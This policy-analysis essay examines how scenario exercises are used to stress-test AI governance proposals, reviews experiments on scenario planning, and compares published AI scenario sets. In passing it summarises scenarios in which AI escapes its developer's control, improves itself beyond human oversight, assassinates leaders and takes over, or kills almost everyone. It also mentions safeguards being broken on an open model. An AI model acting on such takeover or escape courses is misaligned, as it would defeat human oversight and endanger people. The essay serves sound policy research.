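Eventually someone has to choose a proposal. If one proposal is better in three futures and another is better in the fourth, choosing either one implies a judgement about how much weight the fourth future deserves. Leaving the weight unstated only makes that judgement harder to criticise. Excluding a future is also a judgement, because it gives that future a weight of zero.

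The best use of weights is to find out which disagreements matter. The earlier calculation did this for the chance of collapse alone, but testers can vary all four probabilities. Let s, p, c and t be the probabilities of scaling, plateau, collapse and transformation. With the invented scores, the international agreement has a higher expected score than the resilience programme if

3s + 6t > p + 6c.

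Someone who gives scaling 70%, plateau 20%, collapse 5% and transformation 5% gets 2.4 on the left and 0.5 on the right, and so prefers the agreement. Someone who swaps the figures for scaling and transformation prefers it even more strongly, so these two people's disagreement about how fast AI will change the world doesn't affect this choice. Someone who gives plateau 70%, scaling 15%, collapse 10% and transformation 5% gets 0.75 on the left and 1.3 on the right, and so prefers resilience. The useful debate is therefore about how likely plateau and collapse are.

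The agreement wins for about 61% of all possible combinations of weights. This does not mean it has a 61% chance of being the better choice, because counting every combination equally is itself an assumption, like giving every future equal weight. The test also assumes that the scores are correct.

### From water to AI governance

The water studies all start with a model that researchers accept as a reasonable description of the lake or river. They can then run the same plan through thousands of futures and know that any change in the result comes from the futures. AI governance has no such model. If workshop participants score a proposal differently in a second set of futures, the futures may explain the change, or the participants may have judged differently that day.

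The figures from these studies therefore do not apply to AI governance, and neither does the finding that rankings mostly hold. In the lake model, every future obeyed the same equations. An AI proposal may depend on chips being scarce in one future and on inspectors being paid in another, so the top-ranked proposal is much more likely to change. The reasoning about why rankings change still applies because it is only arithmetic, and so does the warning that the harshest future largely determines the result under a worst-case rule.

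AI testers can still run a small version of the lake experiment. One group could write a collapse that begins with a war over Taiwan, another could write one that begins with a pandemic, and both could score the same three proposals. They should compare the winners instead of calculating a rank correlation, because three proposals make only three pairs, and reversing one pair cuts τ from 1 to one third. If the groups then swapped scenarios and scored the proposals again, they could see whether a different winner came from the scenario or from the judges.

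## Do people decide better after working with scenarios?

Testing a proposal against four futures is worthwhile only if it helps the people who score the proposal in each future and then advise a minister. Supporters of scenario planning, which includes archetype workshops, often treat three claims as one: that scenarios change people's judgements, that they improve them, and that some kinds of scenario improve them more than others. Researchers have fairly good evidence that scenarios change judgements, but much less that they improve them. No experiment seems to have compared archetypes with any other set of scenarios.

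### Experts change their recommendations

The best evidence on working professionals comes from American transport planning. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) describe one-day workshops they ran at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal agency. The hosts chose participants, including executives and government planners, for their knowledge and told them their advice would feed into long-range plans.

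At the state department and the port, participants first advised for or against each investment on a list, such as highways and rail lines, and recorded how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three or four scenarios, keeping a similar mix of employers in each. Groups of 10 to 15 discussed their scenario, divided 100 points among the investments by how useful each would be in that future, and vetoed one to three as wasteful. Participants answered the original questions again, compared the verdicts from all the scenarios, and answered once more. GO-Science recommends much the same arrangement for policy stress-testing, with one group per scenario.

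At the port, people changed 71% of their 404 judgements after working with a single scenario, and the changes tended to match that scenario. When a group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the changed judgements became more favourable, compared with 47% of changed judgements overall. When a group had found an investment wasteful, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% overall.

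This shift is a little worrying, because participants were asked what the port should do over the next 30 years, but each studied a randomly assigned future. Some may have learned something, such as that a new rail line would be useful if trade patterns changed. But spending a morning on one scenario may also have made that future seem more likely to them, and the design can't separate the two effects. The design is also partly circular, because the votes that classed investments as useful came from the same people whose recommendations changed.

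People who had been most certain beforehand changed about 36% of their judgements at each site, compared with 56% of all judgements at the state department and 71% at the port. Some of this difference arises because people who are already certain that an investment is right cannot become more favourable to it. Phadnis and colleagues also suggest that experts may discount a scenario that conflicts with what they already believe. If so, a workshop on AI would have the least effect on officials with the firmest views about when superhuman AI will arrive.

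The federal workshop tested whether considering several scenarios together makes people prefer flexible plans. Its 27 experts chose a strategy for each of 13 types of infrastructure. The strategies ranged from building specific projects to setting money aside. The share of answers that favoured specific projects, the least flexible strategy, fell from 65% to 50%, while the share that favoured the second most flexible strategy rose from 12% to 23%. Half the answers still favoured specific projects, perhaps because the experts thought American infrastructure needed repairs whatever happened.

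None of the workshops had a control group, so anything else that happened during the day could have contributed to the results. The federal questionnaire also drew attention to how flexible each strategy was, which may have hinted at the answer the researchers expected. The statistical test treated 351 answers as independent although each expert supplied 13 of them, so the result is less certain than it looks.

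Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, studied how people say they make decisions. The sample was 170 people from ten American organisations who did scenario planning and 44 others who did not, although the paper's subtitle refers to four companies. Both groups rated 25 statements from 1 to 5, before and after the scenario planning. The table gives the average score for each style.

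| Style | Scenario group, before | Scenario group, after | Comparison group, before | Comparison group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational (logical, step by step) | 3.78 | 2.71 | 2.97 | 2.96 |
| Intuitive (hunches and feelings) | 2.91 | 4.02 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| Dependent (seeks advice) | 2.85 | 3.57 | 2.89 | 2.96 |
| Avoidant (puts decisions off) | 2.36 | 1.67 | 2.31 | 2.77 |
| Spontaneous (decides in a hurry) | 2.54 | 1.85 | 3.01 | 2.94 |

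Less procrastination and more consultation sound like gains. The fall in the rational score is harder to welcome, because it means participants agreed less with statements such as "I make decisions in a logical and systematic way". Bodin and colleagues see the shift towards intuition as a sign of more creative thinking, but an official who commissions a stress test wants people to check assumptions one by one.

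The changes are also suspiciously large. The questionnaire is meant to measure a habit, yet the rational and intuitive scores each moved by more than a standard deviation over a few workshops. Participants filled it in at the end of a session, so they may have been describing what they had just done. The researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, and the groups started far apart on the rational score. The paper also reports almost identical figures as means in one place and as medians in another, so one of its tables is probably mislabelled.

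### Do scenarios make people less sure of themselves?

People who estimate uncertain quantities usually give ranges that are too narrow. Scenario planners have long hoped that reading about several futures would correct this. Two early laboratory studies reached opposite conclusions about whether it does.

Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple scenario development*, had business students forecast quantities they had chosen themselves, such as a firm's market share. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges, which suggests less confidence. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, gave 186 people one scenario, two or none, then had them forecast over the next fifty years a quantity such as the murder rate in Chicago. Reading any scenario raised their confidence, and two conflicting scenarios did not lower it compared with one.

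The transport experts fell between the two. At the port, their average confidence was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% after it, although 69% of the individual judgements changed.

The findings probably conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Schoemaker measured the width of a range, whereas Kuhn and Sniezek separated confidence from uncertainty and found that the number and type of scenarios did affect uncertainty. Someone who has just read about Chicago may feel better informed and still give a wide range. Familiarity may also matter, since a student who knows nothing about a subject gains confidence from almost any information, while a port executive already has plenty of it. Schoemaker's experiment also lacked a control group, so the ranges might have widened because students thought about the question for longer.

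Other forecasting experiments mostly agree with Kuhn and Sniezek's. In *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*, Önkal, Sayim and Gönül (2013) gave people past data and model forecasts, along with a best-case story, a worst-case story, both or neither. The stories increased confidence. Schnaars and Topol (1987) found that optimistic, pessimistic and middle scenarios made forecasters more confident but not more accurate. Schoemaker's result is the main evidence for expecting four futures to cure overconfidence by themselves.

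### Why a vivid story seems likely

Ian Lustick and Philip Tetlock call scenarios "colorful inside-view accounts of events", in a passage that Steinmann quotes. An inside view imagines how one case would unfold, instead of asking how often such things happen. The danger is that each added detail makes a story easier to picture but can only make it less probable, because for any two events

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, if A happens) ≤ P(A).

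People often judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, an error that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In the classic demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an outspoken woman named Linda, and most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Later experiments repeatedly found the same error, though how often people make it depends on the wording.

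One explanation is that people's estimates behave more like a weighted average of the parts than like their product. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a war that closes the shipping lanes around Taiwan, and an 80% chance that such a war would leave many data centres idle. The chance of both is 8%. Somebody who averages the two figures, giving the less likely one a weight of 0.8, gets

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 80% = 24%.

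Adding the idle data centres to the story made the war seem more than twice as likely as it did alone. Memory aids bring people's estimates closer to the product of the probabilities of the steps, so testers who discuss probabilities should write down each step of a story and its chance.

Schoemaker argued that scenario planning makes good use of this error. When several contrasting stories all seem likelier than they should, people become less overconfident in a single future. Imagine an official who gives continued scaling 85% and plateau, collapse and transformation 5% each. Four vivid stories might raise these to 90%, 20%, 20% and 20%, which add up to 150%. Scaled back to 100%, they become 60% for continued scaling and about 13% for each of the others. The official is now less confident in continued scaling but thinks societal collapse is nearly three times as likely as before, although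 the stories contained no new evidence. The change is an improvement only if 85% was too high.

Evidence that scenario workshops improve decisions is weak. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023) report that neither the transport workshops nor their own similar experiment replicated Schoemaker's result. They conclude that the conjunction fallacy may not be how scenario planning works. But the transport study measured confidence in recommendations, not how likely participants thought each scenario was, so it tests this explanation only indirectly.

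Showing people several futures can change how they judge each one. In the two experiments in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, participants forecast product demand or a stock index, assuming that a best-case or worst-case story came true. Their forecasts for one story depended on whether they had also seen the opposite one, which should have made no difference. A tester's mark for how a licence would do in a capability plateau may likewise depend on whether the tester has just read about a collapse. Giving each group a single future avoids this but risks the absorption seen at the port, so it makes sense to collect marks from separate groups first and let them compare afterwards.

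An optimistic and a pessimistic story may not balance each other either. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, showed 68 business students 20 weeks of past demand for six phones and tablets and asked them to forecast the next week. One group saw only the figures, while the others also read a mildly or strongly worded pair of such stories. The researchers had made all the figures by adding random noise to a constant 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125.

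| Forecaster | Average error (units) |
|---|---|
| Students with no scenarios | 16.9 |
| Students with two mild scenarios | 24.3 |
| Students with two strong scenarios | 23.4 |
| Forecasting software | 10.7 |

The students with scenarios also made worse production decisions and were just as overconfident. They seem to have followed whichever scenario matched the most recent figure and discounted the other, which made them more likely to mistake noise for a trend. Similarly, participants in an AI workshop might favour a transformation scenario in the week of an impressive model release and a plateau scenario after a disappointing one.

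### Are the new judgements better?

The Goodwin experiment had a correct answer, which is rare in this field. It was also a hard test for scenarios, because demand changed only by chance and no story could have helped. Most long-range decisions have no known correct answer, so researchers have to choose another standard for a good decision, and their choice affects what they find.

In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) judged decisions by their consistency. They randomly assigned 252 graduate management students to a full scenario process, part of one or a control group, then tested them for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are presented as a gain or as a loss. The full scenario process reduced this bias. This is useful evidence because framing bias can be recognized as an error without knowing the future. The students also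 reported better decisions than people who had used traditional planning tools, but these were self-ratings. Derbyshire and colleagues doubt that the results carry over to executives, whose problems are much more complex than the exercise.

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which participants recommended a strategy for managing a hypothetical fishery to meet several aims. Their software presented the uncertainty either as scenarios or as forecasts (best-estimate probabilities, according to the Center for Climate Systems Research's project description). The standard was robustness, meaning how well a strategy did across the full range of uncertainty. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often, largely because it paid more attention to the worst cases.

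This result is the most relevant to stress-testing, which aims to find robust proposals. Whether these participants chose better depends on the forecasts. If the probabilities were sound, following them might work better on average than guarding against the worst case. The robust choice is easier to defend when nobody can know the probabilities, as under deep uncertainty. Focusing on worst cases also has the same drawback as the maximin rule, because one extreme future can determine the decision.

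The strongest evidence of improvement comes from a business game. In Healey and Hodgkinson's *Overcoming strategic persistence* (2024), people played several rounds of a strategy simulation in which they had to abandon their old strategy to succeed. Players who imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and so more likely to switch to the winning one. The exercise worked less well for players who had been very successful with the old strategy.

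The score in the game was objective, which makes this more convincing than a questionnaire. But the researchers designed the game so that switching strategy was right, and an exercise that merely made players restless would also have helped them win. A fair test of judgement would include a version in which the old strategy stayed best, to see whether working with scenarios led players to abandon it. The result about past success also matches what happened among the most certain transport experts. A government whose AI rules had worked through years of continued scaling might be the least willing to see that those rules no longer worked.

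Scenarios helped when the world changed and people were stuck in a habit, and did harm when the best guess was the long-run average, so these experiments conflict less than they seem to. Long-range AI policy looks more like the business game than like forecasting next week's phone sales.

*Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) examined scenarios that scenario discovery had extracted from model runs. In two experiments, people preferred descriptions that analysts had made simpler and more accurate by combining variables. Combining them worked mainly when the variables were alike. For example, chip prices combine more naturally with electricity prices, as the cost of training, than with an inspector's workload.

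Parker and colleagues also interviewed experts about both kinds of scenario. The experts found the traditionally written ones easier to understand and better for working out what to examine. They thought the model-derived ones contained more relevant information and were more useful for weighing trade-offs and choosing. This supports using both, as in the combined design of archetypes and RDM. However, the experts were judging usefulness, and the researchers did not check whether anyone decided better.

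### What happens in real organisations

Few people have checked whether scenario exercises helped. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review by Lempert and three colleagues at RAND Europe, covered 52 works and found "little compelling evidence" for the large benefits often claimed. Only one study had concretely measured the effect on organisations' performance. In that study, British water companies and IT consultancies that used scenarios had higher profits and returns on capital, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that stronger firms may be more likely to take up scenario planning.

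The review found no study that checked, years later, whether scenario analysis had led organisations to strategies that held up. Governments would most like to have this evidence, but it would take a long time to collect.

Real scenario exercises often miss the surprises they are meant to reveal. In 1999, an American commission on national security examined 20 scenario studies and found that they mostly extended current concerns. In another comparison, 11 of 22 exercises included a sharp break with the past, and none of those 11 relied on a formal model. Public bodies face other difficulties, such as having no single client. One Dutch planning project continued even though its participants had three contradictory ideas of what the scenarios' main axes meant.

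Scenarios may lack surprises partly because of how the instructions are worded. In the most recent controlled experiment, *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) asked people to give extreme values for outcomes such as British deaths in further waves of coronavirus. Some were asked for extremes that were still "probable", some for extremes that were still "plausible", and some for "surprising" ones. The "surprising" values were more extreme than the others, while the "probable" and "plausible" values did not differ significantly. A follow-up showed that participants understood "probable" and "plausible" in similar ways.

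That is a problem for the many planners who avoid probabilities by asking only for plausible futures, since participants may leave out whatever they consider unlikely. An organiser who wants participants to consider a real collapse or transformation should probably ask for surprising futures. More extreme values are not necessarily more accurate, though, and the experiment did not test whether they lead to better decisions.

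Organisations also differ in how willing they are to listen. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a successful exercise with a failed one and concludes that interviews beforehand can help show how receptive an organisation will be. The European review adds that managers may reject scenarios that reveal a threat they can do nothing about. An AI workshop risks that reaction if every proposal scores zero after a collapse, so it should include at least one measure that could help.

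Newer work has not filled the gap. *Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking* (Wu, 2025) compared an ordinary workshop with an AI-assisted one among 32 managers in three Taiwanese firms, but relied on the managers' own perceptions of the process.

### Archetypes against other scenarios

Derbyshire and colleagues (2023) cite a count of 23 ways of creating scenarios and note that researchers have tested few of them. Most of the studies above used best and worst cases, scenarios built from two main uncertainties, or scenarios taken from a model. Steinmann's comparison included generic archetypes, but it measured how much of a computer model's range each set of scenarios covered and involved no human judges.

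An experiment could settle the matter by randomly giving each group either the four archetypes, four scenarios built from two uncertainties, or high, middle and low forecasts. Every group would assess the same proposals. Researchers could measure decision quality with Healey and Hodgkinson's method, having the groups run a policy in a simulated world. The rules of that world would change partway through in some versions and stay the same in others, so that neither sticking with a policy nor changing it would always work best.

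Members of a group influence one another, so the group is the unit to count. A common rule of thumb for the number of groups needed under each condition is

n ≈ 16 / d²,

where d is the difference the researchers hope to detect, in standard deviations. For a difference of half a standard deviation, that means 64 groups per condition, or 192 in all. With eight people in each group, the experiment would need 1,536 participants, about six times as many as Meissner and Wulf had. Government offices that already run scenario workshops could collect part of the evidence more cheaply by varying the kind of scenario at random between groups and keeping each participant's marks from before and after.

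## Which futures do existing AI scenario exercises leave out?

A scenario exercise can prepare people only for the futures it contains. Few officials who stress-test an AI policy will write their own scenarios, because published sets based on expert consultation already exist. GO-Science hopes that departments across the British government will treat its 2026 scenarios as a shared baseline. If they do, their plans will be easier to compare, but every plan will omit any future missing from the set.

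### How each team chose its futures

The British government's first set, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), was meant to inform Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The team picked five important and very uncertain factors: what AI can do, who owns and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and relations between countries. Two extreme outcomes for each factor give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other, a technique called morphological analysis, and discarded the combinations that made no sense. Experts voted on the remaining 13 and chose the five they considered most diverse and informative.

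GO-Science deliberately included no largely benign future among its five scenarios. Most of its experts thought a good outcome would require government action, and the scenarios include no action by the British government. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", technology companies use capable but narrow systems to automate jobs, and the public turns against them. "AI 'Wild West'" has many moderately capable systems, some of them designed for malicious use. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" involves accidents and misuse of powerful open-source models. In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", one system may be so general that nobody can evaluate it fully. In "AI Disappoints", progress is slower than expected and investors look elsewhere.

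The June 2026 set has six factors because it treats job losses as a separate factor. GO-Science scores each factor from 1 to 5. A 5 on distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier, a 5 on security means that AI behaves as intended and misuse is limited, and a 5 on cooperation means that countries agree on shared standards.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
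|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Six factors with five possible scores each allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, so any five scenarios omit almost all of them. Surprisingly, none of GO-Science's scenarios combines high capability with low adoption, though GO-Science acknowledges that the two could coexist. Whenever capability is 3 or more, adoption is at least 4. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to rise quickly while organisations take years to change, so a department can't use these scenarios to find out how its plans would do in the future they expect.

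*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, varies only the pace at which AI's abilities improve. In its four scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each scenario has a historical parallel. The parallel for a stall is the speed of airliners, which rose sharply between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The parallel for a slowdown is the search for antibiotics, which became harder once researchers had found the easy ones.

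Hobbs and colleagues describe each future by scoring AI on nine abilities, including language, creativity and physical manipulation, from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. They add eight variants with uneven abilities, such as "Forgetful AI", which is creative but learns poorly after its release. Governments, wars and public opinion appear only as factors that might speed up or slow down progress. The paper does not claim to cover every plausible future.

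The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, narrowed 25 factors to nine and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One is whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. Another is whether at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, have made a binding agreement to restrict the most advanced models.

Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of answers. The team looked for pairs and triplets of answers that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and it describes four. For example, it ruled out combinations with an arms race but no automated AI research, because it thought governments would not treat AI as a security priority without that automation. Excluding those four pairs and triplets leaves, by calculation, 210 of the 512 combinations. The team then used its own judgement to group the remaining combinations into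 about ten stories, the most it thought readers could handle.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five scenarios with two endings each. In "Plateau", AI reaches technical limits. In "Big AI", a few companies dominate. In "Diplomacy", an AI that escapes its developer's control frightens governments into cooperating. In "Arms race", the United States and China compete for military advantage. In "Take-off", AI improves itself until humans can no longer follow.

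*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows one story until late 2027, then splits into two endings. In one, the race with China continues and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the leading American project slows down long enough to bring its AI under control, but still builds superintelligence afterward.

These teams did not work independently. Hobbs and Docherty, who led the OECD paper, also advised the Centre for Future Generations, and Hobbs advised GO-Science on its 2026 set. The Centre also consulted Davidson, Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on *AI 2027*. Shared advisers can improve every exercise, but when two exercises leave out the same future, the teams may have heard the same opinions rather than reached the same judgment independently.

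### What the sets cover

The table codes each set against the four archetypes and discipline. "Yes" means at least one scenario or ending shows the archetype's defining condition as an established state of the world. "Partly" means the condition is brief, mild or mixed with something else, or arrives only as the story ends. "No" means the condition is absent or appears only as a risk or a possible cause of something else. The codes are judgements, and another reader might change several.

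| Set | Continued scaling | Capability plateau | Societal collapse | Discontinuous transformation | Discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science, 2024 | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| GO-Science, 2026 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Centre for Future Generations | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| *AI 2027* | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |

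The two British scenarios may not count as plateaus, because AI keeps improving in both. In Slow Burn, progress slows only after 2028, and even the lowest capability score means AI substantially more capable than 2026's. A "yes" for Hobbs and colleagues covers only what AI can do, because their scenarios don't describe whether institutions cope.

The stories in which AI takes over are the hardest to classify. In the "Loss of control" ending of *Take-off*, machines assassinate political leaders and run the planet for their own purposes. By 2196, 220 million people remain, living comfortably in protected zones. Human government has collapsed, but production has not, and the machines are colonising other stars. The race ending of *AI 2027* similarly leads to near-extinction, which Dator would count as collapse. Both are rated "partly" because they offer almost no help in testing whether a policy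 works without electricity or ministry staff.

Five scenario sets are too few to show that no AI scenario includes an ordinary collapse. Outside AI, the Global Scenario Group included a general breakdown in its scenarios as early as the 1990s, so the idea was available to all these teams.

### How collapse drops out

GO-Science's Open Frontier scenario contains the beginnings of a collapse. Conflict in East Asia disrupts supply chains, chips run short and AI progress slows after 2028. Yet by 2030 markets have stabilised, businesses are adopting cheap open models and productivity has risen considerably. The conflict slows AI but has surprisingly little lasting effect on anything else.

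The Centre for Future Generations goes further in "Hot war", one ending of its "Arms race" scenario. Chinese troops land in Taiwan, American drones destroy the island's main chip factories, and China strikes data centres in the United States. The United States warns that it will treat another such attack as a nuclear first strike. The story stops there, before the events that would matter most for testing governance proposals against collapse. In the Centre's accompanying projections, the invasion appears as a slowdown in the growth of computing power used to train AI.

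The Centre considered making a Taiwan crisis and a global economic crisis separate factors, but it classified both as "upstream". It wanted its nine questions to be as independent of one another as possible, and it reasoned that both crises would affect AI through things the questions already covered. For instance, losing Taiwan's factories would make automated AI research less likely and an arms race more likely.

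This reasoning is sound under one condition. Let x stand for the answers to the nine questions, u for an upstream event and r for how well a proposal does. Leaving out u is harmless if

r(x, u) = r(x),

that is, if the event affects the proposal only through the nine answers. A ban on very large training runs might meet this condition if a blockade did no more than make chips scarce. But a blockade that also caused a long depression could leave the regulator without staff, and none of the nine questions asks whether governments can still enforce their laws.

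The Centre also classified a discontinuous take-off as upstream, but still made take-off one of its five scenarios. One of the nine questions covered automated AI research, which could lead to runaway progress, but none covered a comparable cause of a breakdown of government or trade.

GO-Science's scoring scales have a similar effect. The lowest score for adoption still means that people and businesses use AI regularly, and the lowest for cooperation means fragmentation, conflict and disrupted AI supply chains. The six headings can describe a collapse, but it would fall below the bottom of several scales. Suppose a pandemic in 2027 shut down most international trade for a decade. The best models might be those of 2027, or older ones that could run on surviving computers. Anybody with a copy and a generator would have access, nobody would repair security flaws, and few governments would be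 able to negotiate about AI.

GO-Science suggests handling unexpected events in a separate exercise on shocks. It gives three examples: nobody can evaluate a general AI across all its uses, the leading technology companies lose their lead, and the world unites behind safety standards. None involves a war, a pandemic or a long power failure, so an official could follow the guidance and complete both the scenario and shock exercises without considering such events.

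### Do the reasons for leaving it out hold up?

The British and OECD scenarios end in 2030, but that short horizon does not rule out a collapse. Four years is enough for wars to begin and pandemics to spread, and in Take-Off it is enough for AI to outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A set that allows for such rapid change could also include a collapse. The horizon is still the most obvious defence for leaving one out, because a lasting breakdown may seem unlikely in four or five years, and it would be hard to show that a breakdown was lasting in a story that ended so soon.

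Laws also stay in force beyond the period the scenarios cover. If, for illustration, the chance of a collapse were 0.5% a year, it would be 1 − 0.995⁴, or about 2%, over four years and nearly 10% over 20 years. GO-Science already adds an outlook to 2040 to each scenario, so it could do the same for a scenario with a collapse.

A team may also reply that its job is to describe the future of AI, and that other officials plan for wars and pandemics. This justifies leaving most of the detail about food and fuel out of an AI scenario, but not ignoring what happens to AI policy. Emergency planners are unlikely to ask what would happen to a licensing authority, or to models people have already downloaded, because those questions belong to the AI team.

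Plausibility filters are a weak justification for these omissions. Morphological analysis can only reject combinations of outcomes that were listed, and collapse was never listed. The Centre for Future Generations dropped the Taiwan crisis to avoid overlap between its factors, not because it judged the crisis implausible. Neither the Centre nor GO-Science estimated how likely its scenarios are, so neither can justify omitting collapse as less likely than the futures it kept.

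The best defence of leaving futures out is that readers can absorb only so many stories. In a workshop of 16 people with one group per scenario, five scenarios already leave about three people in each group, and a sixth would make the groups smaller. Instead of adding a scenario, testers could replace one that matters little to the proposal. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy describe AI with the same abilities and differ mainly in jobs, market power and international relations. Dropping one of them might make little difference when testing a rule about laboratory safety, but it would remove the most useful comparison in the set when testing a retraining programme.

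Testers could also run a shorter exercise on collapse, asking what a proposal would still do if the body that enforces it no longer existed, and whether anything built or stored under it would still help. Some proposals would fail within a few minutes, and a minister who accepted that weakness would at least know about it.

### Is restraint missing too?

GO-Science leaves out British government policy, so no scenario contains a British pause on AI development, but the scenarios could still include restraint by other countries. The 2026 scenarios already include many policies of other governments, such as export controls and American control over access to the best models. In Augmented Growth, the Five Eyes countries, which include Britain, have agreed on safety standards. Since a scenario can include an agreement that Britain has joined, one could also include an agreement to stop training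 more powerful models.

The cooperation scale leaves out agreed limits on AI's abilities. Its highest score represents shared standards among countries that still compete. Hobbs and colleagues do allow for restraint, but only as one of several possible causes of a stall, alongside falling investment and the technical limits of current methods. Their stalled future therefore doesn't separate a stall caused by technical limits from one caused by deliberate policy, and that difference may matter for a policy that depends on inspectors.

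The two sets coded "partly" treat restraint as something people do, with negotiations, cheating and politics. Their stories are short, however.

| Ending | What people limit | How long the story follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable pause | The United States and China block the public release of stronger models, while companies keep developing them | A little over two years, until a trial programme weakens the pause |
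| Licensed utopia | Companies need a licence and may develop models only up to a threshold, which treaty countries review each year | About one year |
| Multipolar world | The United States and China pause some military AI, and governments restrict commercial uses | A little over one year |
| The cognitive revolution | Humanity slows progress while it decides what future it wants | The closing paragraph |
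| *AI 2027*, slowdown | The leading American project delays more powerful AI | Some months |

The first four endings come from the Centre for Future Generations, and "Unstable pause" is the most useful for testing proposals. In it, outside scientists can't make advanced AI safer because the pause denies them access to it. Military work continues in secret, and each government worries about hidden data centres. Then FrontierAI, the leading company, argues that releasing its system would bring enormous economic growth and keep America ahead of China. The President approves a year-long trial in closed government facilities, and Beijing starts its own within days. A treaty designer could use this scenario to ask, for example, whether outside researchers should have access to restricted models.

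"Licensed utopia" is less of a test, because researchers solve the main technical problem of controlling AI before countries sign the treaty. By the end the economy is growing at 7% a year, so the scenario doesn't closely match Dator's discipline. The ending shows how a licensing system might work once AI is safe enough to license, but not how people would put up with a limit that deprived them of cures and income year after year.

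None of these endings follows a limit into its tenth year, when it would probably be hardest to keep. This omission favours proposals for a pause, because the stories include a pause's early benefits but leave out most of the problems of maintaining it. It also works against those proposals, because no pause in the stories lasts long enough for people to learn how to run one well.

### Futures in which little goes wrong

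Teams also leave out futures in which little goes wrong, for understandable reasons. GO-Science wanted its 2024 scenarios to give policymakers difficult problems. It added Augmented Growth in 2026 to balance risks with opportunities, but even in that scenario officials struggle to confirm that countries are following the safety standards. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, which it considered plausible but less relevant to policymakers.

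Futures in which the danger never materialises help testers see a policy's downsides. In "Decentralised mayhem", the second ending of Plateau, a research collective breaks the safeguards on an open model, hackers exploit the uncensored versions that follow, and ransomware spreads through shops, local governments and delivery networks. A ban on publishing powerful models looks excellent in that future. In a future where open models spread and cause little harm, the same ban would deprive hospitals and small companies of cheap software with little benefit. If testers see only the first future, they will find no regret to weigh against the ban's benefits and will tend to favour it.

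The Centre offers one partial counterexample in "A bright winter", the other ending of Plateau. In that ending, open models keep prices low, large organisations defend themselves against rising cybercrime, and the feared AI-designed bioweapon never appears. Testing a ban against both endings will teach more than testing it against only the more dramatic one.

### How quickly scenarios age

GO-Science warned that parts of its first set of AI scenarios might soon become dated. It had consulted experts in 2023, the government published the scenarios in April 2025, and GO-Science had rewritten all of them by June 2026. The Centre for Future Generations listed the 2024 US presidential election among its uncertainties, but the election was over before the project ended. The Centre also added an ending with a less concentrated AI industry after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its competitive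 open models.

The OECD's stalled future became outdated even faster. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025 and assumed that, in a stall, the software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate would grow from those that take a person about two hours to those that take four hours by 2030. In February 2026, the month their paper came out, METR's estimate for the best models was already 12 hours, according to GO-Science, three times the level assumed for 2030. The stalled future can now happen only if people lose AI capabilities they already have, which only a collapse could plausibly cause.

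Their other scenarios allow a more exact comparison. Suppose the first doubling of task length takes d months and each later one takes g times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

T(n) = d · (gⁿ − 1) / (g − 1) months,

or simply n · d if g is 1. Hobbs and colleagues start from the seven-month trend. They make each doubling take 30% longer when progress slows (g = 1.3) and 10% less time when it accelerates (g = 0.9). Going from two hours to 12 takes about 2.6 doublings.

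| Scenario | Months to go from 2 hours to 12 |
|---|---|
| Progress slows | 23 |
| Progress continues | 18 |
| Progress accelerates | 17 |
| What METR's estimates showed | About 4, counting from October 2025 |

The two-hour starting point may be a few months older than October, and individual estimates like this have wide margins of error. Even so, the jump was well ahead of the fastest path in the paper. The three paths also hardly differ at first, because a change of 10% or 30% per doubling takes several doublings to show. An official tracking task lengths to identify the scenario would have learned almost nothing in the first year, even if AI had followed one of the paths exactly.

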